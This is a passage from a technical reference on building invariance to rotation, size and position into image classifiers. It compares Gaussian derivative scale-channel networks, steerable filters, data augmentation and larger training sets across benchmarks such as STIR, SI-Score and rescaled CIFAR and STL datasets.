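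The copies of each filter share their weights, which saves memory but does not reduce the number of multiplications. With four copies of each filter, a layer that produces 64 feature maps needs only 16 independent filters and a quarter of the weights of an ordinary layer of the same size.

A quarter turn of a square image moves pixels without interpolation, so an architecture can guarantee exact invariance to it. Subsampling can still break this invariance. If a row contains the values a, b, c and d, a stride of 2 keeps a and c. After a half turn the row reads d, c, b, a, and the same stride keeps d and b. A row of five values doesn't have this problem, because the stride keeps the first, third and fifth values in either direction. A tester can check for this fault by turning an image by 90 and 180 degrees and comparing the class scores with those for the original, which should agree except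 for rounding errors.

The guarantee doesn't apply at other angles. A smooth edge filter's response is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the filter and the edge, so at 45 degrees the best of the four copies responds at only 71% of full strength. More selective filters do worse. The plus-sign filter from the beginning of this reference is unchanged by a quarter turn, so its four copies are identical, and all four give −3 at the centre of a plus turned by 45 degrees.

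Using eight orientations, as in the networks Kvinge and colleagues tested, raises the worst case for the edge filter to 92%. But rotating a small grid of weights by 45 degrees requires interpolation, so the guarantee is approximate even at the angles it is meant to cover.

Built-in invariance can also be unwanted. A network that is invariant to half turns can't distinguish a 6 from a 9, however many labelled examples it is trained on. The designer can pass the orientation of each response to the final layer, but then the network is no longer guaranteed to be invariant.

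### Matching filters to the size of the object

Four quarter turns return an image to its starting position, so four rotated copies of a filter cover all quarter-turn rotations. But repeatedly enlarging or shrinking an image never returns it to its original size, so every design covers only a chosen range of sizes.

One approach, used in the *scale-channel networks* of Jansson and Lindeberg, is to run the same network on several rescaled copies of the image. The plus-sign filter never gave more than 2 on a plus of twice the original size, but halving the image restores the original plus and the response of 5. Enlarging an object moves its response from one copy to the next, so the network must combine the responses in a way that ignores their order, such as taking the maximum. On MNIST Large Scale, only the networks that combined responses this way kept their accuracy at new sizes.

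The alternative is to rescale the filters instead of the image. Enlarging a 3 by 3 grid of weights by interpolation is imprecise, so Sosnovik and colleagues used *steerable filters* in their network SESN (2020). Each filter is a weighted sum of fixed patterns, and training determines only the weights. To enlarge a filter, the network uses larger versions of the patterns with the same weights. DISCO, a successor from 2021, uses patterns adjusted numerically to reduce the errors caused by the pixel grid.

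*Gaussian derivative networks* also rescale their filters, and their patterns are the slopes and curvatures of a Gaussian bell curve. The patterns in SESN are closely related because they are polynomials multiplied by a Gaussian, and every derivative of a Gaussian also has this form.

### Why the scaling factor cancels

In one dimension, the Gaussian of width σ is

g(x; σ) = e^(−x²/2σ²) ÷ (σ√(2π))

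and the filter is

w(x; σ) = sum over n of Cₙ × σⁿ × gₙ(x; σ)

Here gₙ is the nth derivative of g, and the Cₙ are the learned weights. In two dimensions there are also vertical and diagonal derivatives. Perzanowski and Lindeberg mostly use the five first and second derivatives, so a filter of any width has only five weights.

The factor σⁿ makes the responses comparable across sizes. Let f be a row of brightness values and F(x) = f(x/S) the same row enlarged by a factor S. Smoothing the enlarged row with a Gaussian of width Sσ gives

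∫ g(u; Sσ) × f((x − u)/S) du

Now substitute u = Sv. The step du becomes S dv. A Gaussian that is S times as wide is also S times lower, so g(Sv; Sσ) = g(v; σ) ÷ S. The two factors cancel, which leaves

∫ g(v; σ) × f(x/S − v) dv

If L(x) is the original row smoothed with width σ, the smoothed enlarged row is L(x/S).

Stretching a curve makes it less steep. By the chain rule, each differentiation of L(x/S) introduces a factor of 1/S, so the nth derivative is Lₙ(x/S) ÷ Sⁿ. The filter multiplies this by its width to the power n, which is now (Sσ)ⁿ:

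(Sσ)ⁿ × Lₙ(x/S) ÷ Sⁿ = σⁿ × Lₙ(x/S)

S now appears only in the position, so the wider filter gives the same response to the enlarged object as the narrower filter gave to the original, at the corresponding point.

For example, suppose the brightness rises by 200 over 40 pixels, a slope of 5 per pixel. With σ = 2, the first-derivative response in the middle of the slope, multiplied by σ, is about 2 × 5 = 10. At double size the same rise takes 80 pixels, so the slope is 2.5, but the matching filter has σ = 4 and the response is again 10. Without the factor σ, the response would halve whenever an object doubled in size.

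The argument carries over to deep networks. A ReLU acts on each value separately, so equal values stay equal. The next layer therefore receives an enlarged copy of the original feature map, and the same proof applies if that layer's filters are also S times as wide. Perzanowski and Lindeberg extend the proof to *residual* networks, in which each block of layers adds its input to its output. Both are enlarged copies, so their sum is too. Adding the input makes deep networks easier to train. The 2026 version has 18 layers. Instead of using strides, it enlarges the filters by a fixed factor, between 1.13 and 1.32, from one block to the next.

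An architecture can also build in some invariance to lighting. Adding a constant to an image doesn't change its derivatives. If the input is the logarithm of brightness, uniform dimming subtracts a constant, so the output of a first layer made only of derivatives stays the same. This doesn't hold for clipped highlights or a moving lamp, since neither subtracts the same constant everywhere.

### Pooling over sizes

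A single chain of layers with fixed filter widths is equivariant only in the sense that a chain with proportionally wider filters would respond to an enlarged image as the first chain does to the original. For invariance, the network runs several chains in parallel, called *scale channels*, which share all their weights but start from different filter widths.

In each channel, the network first takes the highest score for each class over all positions, or the score at the centre if the objects are always centred. The maximum works better here than the average because the average grows with the area an object covers. The network then combines the channels.

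Suppose five channels, each 1.41 times as wide as the last, give these scores for "dog":

| Image | Narrowest | | | | Widest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Enlarged 1.41 times | new value | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

The scores have moved along by one channel. The maximum is still 6 if the new score is lower than that. The average stays at 1.8 if the new score is 0, like the one that dropped out at the other end, but rises to 2.4 if the new score is 3. A third option, *logsumexp*, adds up the exponentials of the scores and takes the logarithm. It behaves like a smoothed maximum, and a new score of 3 would raise it only from 6.03 to 6.07.

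Perzanowski and Lindeberg compared the three rules and found logsumexp the most reliable. The maximum was more sensitive to the loss of detail in small images, and the average relied more on extra channels beyond the upper end of the range, as the example would suggest.

### Where the guarantee becomes approximate

The proof of invariance assumes an unlimited range of channels with no gaps between them. Real networks depart from this in three ways.

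The channels cover only a limited range of sizes. In the example above, enlarging the 6 by another factor of 1.41 moves it to the widest channel, and enlarging it by the same factor again moves it out of range. The 2026 networks have six channels, with starting widths from 0.35 to 2 pixels.

If neighbouring channels differ by a factor of 1.41, the proof covers only enlargements by 1.41, 2, 2.83 and so on. An object enlarged by 1.19 falls between two channels. These gaps matter little in practice. When Perzanowski and Lindeberg added intermediate channels after training, accuracy at other sizes generally improved only slightly.

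**Pixels have a fixed size.** A Gaussian with a width σ of 0.35 pixels is too narrow for the grid, because the discrete version that these networks use puts 89% of its weight in each direction on a single pixel. The software computes the slope from the difference between the pixels on either side, so the filter spans at least three pixels however small σ is. The narrowest filter is therefore not a half-size copy of the filter with twice the σ, and the cancellation fails for the smallest objects. Shrinking also removes detail, which no filter can recover.

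The edges of the image cause further errors. Wide filters extend past them, where the software fills in the missing pixels, so the response to an object near an edge may change with the object's size.

### STIR's test of rescaled images and filters

Altstidl and colleagues used their STIR benchmark to compare an ordinary convolutional network with designs from the literature and two of their own. All were small, and they gave them similar numbers of weights where possible. The table shows how each handles size and how long one pass through the traffic-sign training data took:

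| Network | Mechanism | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 1.26 s |
| SESN | Steerable filters at four widths, over a twofold range | 2.22 s |
| DISCO | Steerable filters at four widths, over a twofold range | 2.22 s |
| Ensemble | Copies of the image at 64, 32 and 16 pixels | 2.46 s |
| Xu | Interpolated filters from 3 to 11 pixels wide | 3.16 s |
| Kanazawa | Seven rescaled copies of the input to every layer | 3.34 s |
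| PixelPool | Interpolated filters from 7 pixels up to the image width, with the strongest chosen at each pixel | 80.99 s |
| SlicePool | The same filters, with one width chosen for the whole image | 86.35 s |

The two new designs, PixelPool and SlicePool, took more than 60 times as long as the ordinary network because they apply about 30 filter sizes, many of them very large. Altstidl and colleagues hadn't tried to optimise them. The Ensemble took about twice as long as the ordinary network. Its three images together have only 31% more pixels than the original, so a more efficient implementation might be faster.

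No network was best on every dataset. After training on the middle third of the sizes, PixelPool ranked in the top three on three of the four datasets. The Ensemble, SESN, DISCO and SlicePool each ranked in the top three on two. When training covered all sizes, SESN and DISCO were the best networks on traffic signs and the worst on emojis.

The curves of accuracy against size are more informative. On the handwritten digits, accuracy varied least with size for the Ensemble, PixelPool and SlicePool, followed by SESN and DISCO. The other methods did about as well as the ordinary network. No method kept its accuracy over large differences in size. The Ensemble, which is little more than an image pyramid with shared weights, often beat the methods that use steerable filters.

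Altstidl and colleagues suggest that equivariance may matter less than researchers believed, or that the networks are less equivariant than their designers assumed. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that the steerable networks covered too narrow a range of scales. Their filters span a factor of two, but STIR's objects range from 17 to 64 pixels, almost a factor of four. The Ensemble's copies span a factor of four and PixelPool's filters a factor of nine. But range can't explain the whole result, because the Kanazawa network also spans a factor of four and did no better on the digits than the ordinary network.

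Another possible cause is how the networks process the image's edges. Altstidl and colleagues found that PixelPool selected large filters near the centre of the image and small ones near the borders, so filter width followed position in the image rather than the object. SlicePool behaved more as intended. In ten of its 32 final feature maps, the selected width rose with object size, with a correlation above 0.9.

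They also measured the equivariance error directly for four of the networks. On the emojis, networks with lower errors were generally more accurate at new sizes, which supports equivariance as a principle for choosing a design. Among training runs of the same network, however, there was no apparent relation between error and accuracy.

### Gaussian derivative networks in 2026

The 2026 results are much more encouraging. Perzanowski and Lindeberg trained their residual networks at one size and tested them at sizes from half to double that, with five training runs per setting.

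On Rescaled Fashion-MNIST, accuracy at the training size was 94.3%. With the maximum over channels, accuracy barely changed for enlarged clothes and dropped slightly for the smallest. On Rescaled CIFAR-10, accuracy at the training size was 92.2 to 92.5%, and accuracy varied clearly less across sizes than it did for the earlier Gaussian derivative network.

On the harder Rescaled STL-10, where the objects aren't always centred, the networks scored 88.2 to 89.5% at the training size and lost no accuracy at double size when they used the maximum or logsumexp. At half size they lost up to 9 to 11.5 points. Perzanowski and Lindeberg attribute this drop mainly to the pixel grid, and possibly to the mirrored borders around the smaller images.

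A control experiment supports the claim that the parallel channels produce the flat curves. When the same architecture had only one channel, accuracy dropped sharply on all three datasets as object size moved away from the training size. As the theory predicts, channels with wider filters also contributed more as the objects grew. The flat curves are therefore unlikely to come from depth or easy test images alone.

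Built-in invariance to brightness can lower accuracy. The strictest version of the network uses only derivatives in every layer, so no layer responds to a constant level in its input. Letting the later layers also use the smoothed values raised accuracy on Rescaled STL-10 by about 3 points at the training size and about 6 at double size. On Fashion-MNIST, using only derivatives helped slightly.

Handling size in the architecture does not have to lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. On the original STL-10 test, SESN scored 91.5%, while a conventional network with the same number of weights, 11 million, scored 88.5%. A Gaussian derivative network with a single channel and 2.1 million weights scored 89.4%.

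Perzanowski and Lindeberg also ran shallow and deep versions of DISCO on their rescaled datasets. On CIFAR-10, the deep version had about five times as many weights as the Gaussian derivative network and was nearly 4 points more accurate at the training size, but it fell behind once the size differed by a factor of about 1.4. It also lost more accuracy at new sizes than the shallow version, so making a network deeper doesn't by itself help it generalise. Extending DISCO's filters to a fourfold range brought no meaningful improvement, which weakens the idea that a narrow range explains its results on STIR.

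Part of DISCO's deficit comes from the test images. On Rescaled STL-10, cropping the test frames to the width of the training frames raised the deep DISCO's score for objects of the original size by about 6 points, and the Gaussian derivative network's by about 3. Removing some of DISCO's subsampling improved its accuracy on small objects, in some cases by around 10 points, but typically lowered its accuracy on large ones by about as much. Someone who knew DISCO better might have found a better compromise between the two.

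### How far the new results answer STIR

On STIR's traffic signs and aerial objects, the new networks' accuracy varied less with object size than that of SESN, DISCO and PixelPool, whether they were trained on small, medium or large objects. At the sizes used in training, they were only slightly better than the earlier Gaussian derivative networks. They improved mostly at sizes not seen in training, where the designs tested in STIR had struggled. This is good evidence that built-in mechanisms can handle large differences in size.

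The result is weaker evidence that Gaussian derivative filters are the best mechanism. Perzanowski and Lindeberg designed the winning network and tested it themselves. They chose its size for the best performance, while Altstidl and colleagues had kept their networks similar in size. Perzanowski and Lindeberg also left out the Ensemble, which had often beaten the steerable filters. The obvious comparison is therefore with a deep network applied to an image pyramid, using the same pooling rule and a similar number of weights. If that network did as well, shared weights and pooling over sizes would explain the result, rather than the filters.

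The datasets are also small, especially STIR's. Rescaled STL-10 has only ten classes, though its 3,600 test images keep the margin of error to about 1 point. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks' scores come only from the centre of the frame, so those results apply to centred objects. No test used ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

Computation may be the main obstacle to such a test. Without strides, every layer processes the image at full resolution, and the network repeats this for each of its six channels. With training images 96 pixels wide, Perzanowski and Lindeberg had only enough memory to process 17 images at a time. An ordinary input image, 224 pixels wide, has more than five times as many pixels.

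Filtering each feature map separately and then mixing the results cut the number of weights for STL-10 from 2.07 million to 669,000 with similar accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the same change lowered accuracy on enlarged objects by up to 6 points. Training a single channel first and then copying its weights into all six channels for the rest of the training took less computation for the same total number of passes through the data. It also improved accuracy on small objects.

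The developer still has to choose the range of sizes. Perzanowski and Lindeberg set their filter widths to cover the known range of sizes in the test, and a developer who knows the range could also train on resized images. The architecture has an advantage if the range turns out to be wrong. Because all channels share their weights, the developer can add a channel with a wider filter without retraining the network, which in several cases improved accuracy on the largest objects. Adding a narrower filter for smaller objects is less likely to work, because it would fit the pixel grid even worse than the existing filters do.

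## Learning invariance from data

A designer can build shifts, quarter turns and resizing into a network because each has a simple formula. No such formula describes how an image changes when a lamp moves around a mug or a car is photographed from an unusual side. Training data can cover these changes if someone can photograph or simulate them. Baek and colleagues, for example, made networks more robust to changes of exposure by adding retaken photographs to the training set, without changing the architecture.

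Learning invariance from data also adds no computation when the classifier is in use. A Gaussian derivative network with six scale channels runs six copies of its layers on every image, whereas a network trained on resized copies classifies an image as quickly as the same network trained without them. In *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026) write that specialised layers suit only particular tasks and need more computation with each kind of transformation they cover. They note that some recent models of protein folding and molecular shape use data augmentation instead of built-in invariance.

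Developers already collect ever larger sets of photographs for other reasons. If training on them also makes classifiers more invariant, the improvement requires no extra work.

### Augmentation as averaging

Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, describe augmentation as averaging over transformed copies. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss L over the n training images. With augmentation, it minimises

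average loss(θ) = (1 ÷ n) × sum over images x of [average over T of L(θ, T(x))]

At each step, the software applies one random transformation to each image and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the transformed copies, without ever computing the inner average. A single adjustment may differ from the one the full formula would give, but the adjustments match it on average.

The benefit is that the result depends less on the pose each photograph happened to have. Suppose a network's loss is 1 or 3 on a photograph of a cat, depending on which of two equally common poses the photographer caught, and 2 or 6 on a photograph of a dog. The four values have a mean of 3 and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 3.5. Averaging over the poses leaves one value per animal, 2 and 4, with the same mean and a variance of only 1. The missing 2.5 is the average variance between poses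 of the same animal. Chen and colleagues prove that this split always holds:

variance of the loss = variance of the averaged loss + average variance between copies

Less variance lets the network learn as much from fewer photographs. In a small experiment, random flips and crops improved ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10, especially with only half the training set.

The proof assumes that transformed images are as common in the world as the originals. This is roughly true for mirror images of cats but false for upside-down cars. When the assumption fails, averaging still reduces the variance but introduces a bias, because the classifier is trained partly on images it will rarely receive.

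The formula also doesn't force the network to be invariant. It rewards a low loss on every copy, which a network can achieve while giving the correct class a probability of 0.99 on one copy and 0.90 on another.

### Choosing the range

The size of the bias depends on how much the transformations can change an image. Bouyahia and colleagues measure this by the *group diameter*, the largest change that any allowed transformation can make. If the diameter is small, the copies resemble the originals, and the network can still memorise individual training images. Increasing it makes memorising harder, but when the diameter is large the copies no longer resemble real images, so moderate ranges tend to work best.

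A developer can choose the range of size factors for a particular camera from the images it will record. If objects will be 50 to 200 pixels wide at the network's input and are about 100 pixels wide in the training photographs, the factor should run from 0.5 to 2. Drawing the factor uniformly from that interval would enlarge two-thirds of the copies. The software should instead draw the factor's logarithm uniformly, so that shrinking and enlarging are equally common. It is sensible to extend the range slightly at both ends, because the networks that Azulay and Weiss trained on CIFAR-10 were stable mainly within the range of sizes used in training.

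The developer should then check accuracy on unchanged images, for each class separately. When Engstrom and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on random rotations and shifts, this accuracy fell by ten points, but not when they trained it on the worst of ten such transformations of each image. Bouyahia and colleagues cite evidence that augmentation can raise accuracy on some classes while lowering it on others, which an overall average would hide.

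### What larger training sets changed

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether more photographs make a network more invariant. For this they built SI-Score, a test set of 611,608 images. They cut 614 objects from 62 ImageNet classes out of their photographs, leaving out any that were partly hidden, and pasted each onto two of 867 nature photographs without a prominent object of their own. Each part of the test set varies one property:

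| Part | Images | Object's share of the image area | Position | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 92,884 | 1 to 100%, in steps of 1 point | Centre | Upright |
| Position | 479,184 | 20% | 441 points on a grid | Upright |
| Rotation | 39,540 | 20, 50, 80 or 100% | Centre | 18 angles, 20 degrees apart |

Researchers trained ResNet-50 and ResNet-101x3, a deeper network with layers three times as wide, on 1.28 million to 13 million photographs from ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. They then trained all the resulting models further on ImageNet so that they used the same labels.

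As the first training set grew, accuracy became more even across sizes, positions and angles. The larger network was more robust and gained more from the extra data. Accuracy improved most for small objects and for objects near the edges of the frame. Experiments with JFT, Google's internal photo collection, gave similar results.

The first training stage used random crops and mirror flips but no rotated copies, so the more even accuracy across rotation angles probably came from the additional photographs.

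It is harder to tell how much the networks improved. Djolonga and colleagues divided the accuracy at each size or angle by the network's best accuracy, and this ratio can rise even when the gap between the two accuracies stays the same. A network that scores 60% on large objects and 30% on small ones has a ratio of 0.5. If more data adds 20 points to both scores, the ratio rises to 0.63, but the gap is still 30 points. The "small" objects that gained most covered 10 to 20% of the image, so a square one would span about a third to almost half of the frame's width. The golf ball from the discussion of rescaling would count as small at its original size.

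The amount of data and the length of training also had to increase together. Compared with the shortest training on about one million images, training on 13 million images for ten times as many steps reduced ResNet-101x3's errors on other robustness benchmarks by 20 to 30% in most cases. The longest training gave worse results than medium-length training unless the network had all 13 million images.

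The main weakness of SI-Score is that its objects are pasted onto backgrounds. Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) argue in *SI-SCORE* that the resulting flaws matter little because the objects come from real photographs, the results average over more than 1,000 combinations of object and background, and the comparisons are between models. This argument holds only if the flaws affect all models and settings equally. But the flaws change with the size being tested, because enlarging a small cut-out blurs it and shrinking an object exposes more of an unsuitable background.

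The set of images also differs from one angle to the next. Combining every object, background, size and angle would give 88,416 rotated images, but SI-Score contains fewer than half of them. Djolonga and colleagues kept only rotated images with at least 95% of the object in the frame, which probably excludes large, long objects at some angles but not others. In the position test, up to three-quarters of an object may lie outside the frame. When they repeated that test using only objects that were at least half visible, performance still improved slightly more at the edges than at the centre.

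Invariance also depends on factors other than the amount of training data. Yung and colleagues found that vision transformers did better on objects near the edges of the image than convolutional networks with the same training data and similar ImageNet accuracy. A CLIP model was slightly more stable across object positions than a ResNet-50 that was over 10 points more accurate on ImageNet. Replacing BatchNorm with GroupNorm, another method of rescaling a network's internal values, made a ResNet-50 better on small objects and worse on large ones.

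Much larger training sets have not eliminated classifiers' difficulty with small objects. Agarwal and colleagues tested CLIP-style models in 2025 and found that even those trained on a billion or more captioned images still did much worse on smaller objects.

### Recognising new objects at new positions

A network trained on shifted dogs should recognise shifted dogs. It would be more useful if it could then learn a new object at one position and recognise it everywhere, as people do. Biscione and Bowers found that training on ImageNet produces some of this ability, and suspected that the cause was the random crops used in that training. To check, they trained networks on simple objects placed at random positions on a black canvas, then on different objects at the left edge only, and tested these new objects across the whole canvas. The results for VGG16, with the ImageNet version for comparison,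 were:

| First training | Second training, at one position | Accuracy over the whole canvas |
|---|---|---|
| None | Handwritten letters | 5% |
| ImageNet | Handwritten letters | 84% |
| Letters at all positions | Handwritten digits | 96.8% |

Guessing would score about 4% on the letters and 10% on the digits. VGG16 therefore learned an invariance from letters alone that also applied to digits. Across several networks and datasets, initial training worked best when its objects were more varied than the new ones. Training first on ten fixed images of objects, for instance, prepared networks poorly for anything else.

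Part of this pattern comes from the second training stage, which can undo the invariance learned in the first. Biscione and Bowers compared the networks' embeddings of the same object at different positions, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means as different as two unrelated objects. Untrained networks mostly scored below 0.2. After training on shifted objects, they averaged 0.83 on kinds of objects not used in training, but the score fell once the second stage began.

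The objects have to move during the first stage of training. In one experiment, Biscione and Bowers divided the canvas into nine squares and showed two letters in each, so that the training images covered the whole canvas but no letter left its square. VGG16 then recognised the letters only in their own squares, and when it later learned digits at one position, it recognised them only at that position.

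VGG16 did not become fully invariant to position for letters shown only in the upper right quarter, even when other letters in the same training run appeared everywhere. Adding global pooling to the architecture makes much of this training unnecessary. With it, VGG16 reached 98% on new positions without any earlier training.

### Can a network extend a symmetry from some classes to others?

The restricted letters are an example of a general problem. A developer may have photographs of mugs from every side but of forklifts only from the front. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) argue that ordinary networks can't learn from the mugs how a forklift looks when turned. They conclude that these networks have no mechanism for learning a *symmetry* (a set of transformations that leave the label unchanged) that isn't already part of their design.

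One experiment tested whether networks can apply rotation invariance learned from some classes to another, using handwritten digits turned in steps of 45 degrees. Nine classes appeared at all eight angles in training, while the tenth appeared at every angle except upright. A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small vision transformer all did well on new examples of the trained combinations, but much worse on the missing upright digits. Training for over 1,000 passes through the data didn't help. Using more closely spaced angles helped, and with enough of them all three networks succeeded.

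The test is slightly unfair when the missing digit is an upright 6 or 9, because each looks like the other upside down, and training includes those upside-down digits with the other label. This affects only two of the ten digits that Perin and Deny left out in turn.

Their explanation uses the theory of infinitely wide networks. Under certain conditions, training such a network is equivalent to *kernel regression*, which predicts a label from the similarity between images:

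prediction for x = sum over training images xᵢ of [similarity(x, xᵢ) × weight of xᵢ]

The architecture fixes the similarities before training starts, and training determines only the weights, so that every training image gets its correct label.

Take four images, a 4 and a 6, each upright and upside down, with a label of +1 for the 4 and −1 for the 6. An image has a similarity of 1 to itself. Suppose the two poses of a digit have a similarity of 0.2, and any 4 and any 6 a similarity of 0.4. This is plausible because an upside-down 4 can share more pixels with a 6 than with an upright 4. If the upright 4 is missing from training, the weights come out as 2.27 for the upside-down 4 and −1.59 for each 6. The prediction for the upright 4 is

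0.2 × 2.27 − 0.4 × 1.59 − 0.4 × 1.59 = −0.82

so the network labels it a 6. Both poses of the 6 have the same label, from which a person might conclude that turning a digit doesn't matter. Nothing in the calculation applies this to the 4. If the two poses of each digit had a similarity of 0.7 instead, the prediction would be +0.46, which is correct, but only because the missing image would closely resemble one from training.

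Perin and Deny derive a general formula for the error. They arrange the images in a ring so that the two classes alternate, list the similarities between one image and all the others, and break this list down into ripples of different lengths. With λ for the strength of each ripple,

error = (1 ÷ λ of the shortest ripple) ÷ average of (1 ÷ λ) over all ripples

In the example, the list is 1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4. The shortest ripple changes sign at every image, so its strength is 1 − 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.4. The other three strengths are 2, 0.8 and 0.8. The error is 2.5 ÷ 1.375 = 1.82, which is the gap between the correct value of 1 and the prediction of −0.82. The error shrinks when the classes are less alike or when neighbouring poses are more alike, which explains why closely spaced angles helped.

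The theory only approximates real networks, which have a finite width and whose internal measure of similarity changes during training. Perin and Deny also had to average out differences between real digits to fit them into a regular ring. Their formula still matched trained networks reasonably well on digits, but they don't rule out that other networks or datasets, such as ImageNet, would behave differently.

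The formula was least accurate for a convolutional network with global pooling, the design in Perin and Deny's study closest to a modern image classifier. The network's error on missing rotations was very low, although its architecture guarantees invariance only to shifts. Perin and Deny suspect that the network relies on small local patterns shared by rotated copies of a digit. Their broad conclusion is therefore better supported for fully connected networks than for networks like ResNet-50.

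### Why complete augmentation gives a different result

Another theoretical result seems to contradict this one. As Perin and Deny report, Gerken and Kessel showed in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024) that training on fully augmented data makes an *ensemble* of infinitely wide networks equivariant, even on images unlike those in the training set. An ensemble averages the outputs of networks that start from different random weights.

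Kernel regression shows how both results can be true, because its prediction is the average over such an ensemble. For a fully connected network, the similarity between two images doesn't change if both are rotated by the same quarter turn. So if every training image appears in all four orientations with the same label, its four copies get equal weights. Rotating a test image by a quarter turn only swaps its similarities to these copies, so the prediction, which is a weighted sum of the similarities, stays the same. This is true for any test image, even one from a class absent from the training data.

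This condition fails in the example with the missing 4. The two 6s have equal weights, but the 4 has a weight of 2.27 in one pose and none in the other. Gerken and Kessel's result requires complete augmentation of every class, whereas Perin and Deny study cases where augmentation is incomplete for some classes.

The guarantee covers only the ensemble's average output, so a single network can still change its output when an unfamiliar image is rotated. This fits the finding in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* that these changes differed between training runs, since such differences tend to cancel out in an average.

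A developer can approximately meet the condition for in-plane rotation by applying the same augmentation to every class, but rotation in depth requires new photographs or a 3D model of the forklift.

### Which invariances help on new tasks

Many developers take a network that someone else trained and replace only its final layer, so the invariances it learned earlier matter for the new task. In *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024) measured how much they matter, using 61 of SI-Score's objects, pasted onto its backgrounds and shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They used 18 kinds of transformation, including rotation, resizing, brightness and blur.

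In one experiment, researchers trained pairs of networks on images of 30 objects, then froze both networks and trained a new final layer for each to recognise 30 other objects. One network's original training images varied in the same three ways as the images of the new objects, and the other's varied in three different ways. Having the invariances needed for the new task was often as important as the number of training images, the architecture or the choice of training objects, and sometimes more so. In most cases, much of the learned invariance carried over to new kinds of image.

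The experiment probably exaggerates the importance of invariance. Each class consists of a single photograph of one object, so only the background and the transformations vary within a class. A real class such as "dog" also includes different breeds, and recognising them requires more than ignoring rotation and blur. Speicher and colleagues found similar trends on real datasets, though.

They also found that the wrong invariance can harm performance on the new task. For example, a network trained to ignore colour may give ripe and unripe tomatoes nearly the same embedding, and a new final layer can't recover colour information that the embedding has lost. Before reusing a network, developers should therefore check which augmentations it was trained with and measure how much its embeddings change under the variations that matter for the new task.

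## Architecture against data: the direct comparisons

Perzanowski and Lindeberg kept accuracy steady at new object sizes with a built-in mechanism, and Djolonga and colleagues made accuracy more even across sizes and positions with more training photographs. We can't tell from these results which approach works better, because the networks, images and scores all differed. A direct comparison tests both approaches in the same way. Its value depends on what the researchers held equal, especially the training images, network size, the amount of computation and the range of transformations used in training.

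### What training adds to an untrained network

An untrained network has an architecture but has learned nothing from data, so comparing it with a trained copy shows what the data contributed. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, did this for ResNet18 and a large vision transformer. They measured how far a transformation moved an image's embedding:

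invariance = 1 − (distance from x to T(x)) ÷ (distance from x to a transformed copy of another image)

The score is 1 if the embedding doesn't move and 0 if it moves as far away as an unrelated image.

Training on ImageNet raised invariance to shifts and to changes of appearance such as brightness, but lowered invariance to rotation. It didn't change the average invariance to enlargement. Adding the standard random crops and mirror flips made little difference, except for a small gain in invariance to shifts. The transformer was slightly more invariant to shifts than ResNet18, both before and after training.

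Bouchacourt and colleagues conclude that invariance comes mainly from the data, whatever the architecture or augmentation. Their evidence is good for shifts and appearance but weak for size, where training had no effect on average. The two architectures also weren't evenly matched, since the transformer labelled 80% of ImageNet photographs correctly and ResNet18 only 70%. Neither had antialiasing or any other mechanism designed to produce invariance, so the experiment provides little evidence about such mechanisms.

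They also asked which transformations occur naturally in ImageNet. They took two photographs of the same class, transformed one and checked whether its embedding moved closer to the other's. If brightening one photograph of a dog makes it more similar to another, brightness is probably one way dog photographs differ. They repeated this for 1,000 pairs per class and a wide range of transformations.

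No single transformation brought the pairs closer together in every class. The best transformation for each class raised similarity by 3.4% on average, and 78% of these transformations changed appearance rather than geometry. Rotation worked best for textiles such as velvet and wool, which have no right way up. Training had mostly increased invariance to the transformations that ranked highly, which supports the idea that networks learn invariance to whatever varies within a class.

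The search measured similarity with a ResNet18's embedding, so it underrates any variation that the network has learned to ignore. For example, if shifting a photograph doesn't change its embedding, the shift can't bring it closer to another photograph. Bouchacourt and colleagues reduced this problem by using a network trained without augmentation. Choosing augmentations class by class, as the results suggest doing, didn't significantly improve accuracy on ImageNet.

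Architecture seems to matter more in the earlier layers of a network. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* compared six ready-made ImageNet networks. The early and middle layers of the four convolutional networks were more equivariant to shifts and quarter turns than those of a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, a network without convolutions. After global pooling, however, the transformer was the most equivariant to rotation. The two studies are compatible because Bouchacourt and her co-workers measured only the last layer before classification.

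Those six networks differed in size and training as well as architecture, but the same paper's experiments on CIFAR-10 were better controlled. Training with random crops made a ResNet-44 more equivariant to shifts from the middle layers onwards, while mirror flips had no clear effect. Lin and colleagues, using a different score, also found that augmentation increased equivariance. Making a network up to eight times as wide lowered equivariance in its inner layers but did not change the invariance of its final output. Differences between networks' inner layers can therefore come from width rather than design.

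### How much augmentation each architecture needs

Gunasekar (2022), in *Generalization to translation shifts*, made a much more controlled comparison, training five networks with 11 to 18 million weights on the same images for 1,600 passes through the data. Three were versions of ResNet-18, one of them with Zhang's antialiasing. The others were CaiT, a vision transformer, and ResMLP, which uses neither convolutions nor self-attention.

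For training, Gunasekar placed each 32 by 32 CIFAR image in the middle of a 48 by 48 frame filled with the average colour of the training set. For testing, he moved the image to each of the 17 × 17 = 289 possible positions in the frame. The shifts cut off no part of the image, and the border had the same colour as in training, which removes two of the doubts about earlier shift tests.

Without augmentation, accuracy fell by up to about 10% for the convolutional networks and by 30 to 50% for the other two. The strongest augmentation combined shifts of up to four pixels with random distortions, erased patches and blended images. It made all five networks robust to large shifts and brought their accuracy on centred images much closer together:

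| Network | CIFAR-10, no augmentation | CIFAR-10, strongest | CIFAR-100, no augmentation | CIFAR-100, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90.9% | 97.7% | 67.6% | 83.0% |
| ResNet-18 with antialiasing | 92.6% | 97.8% | 70.4% | 81.5% |
| CaiT | 77.6% | 97.3% | 43.4% | 82.5% |
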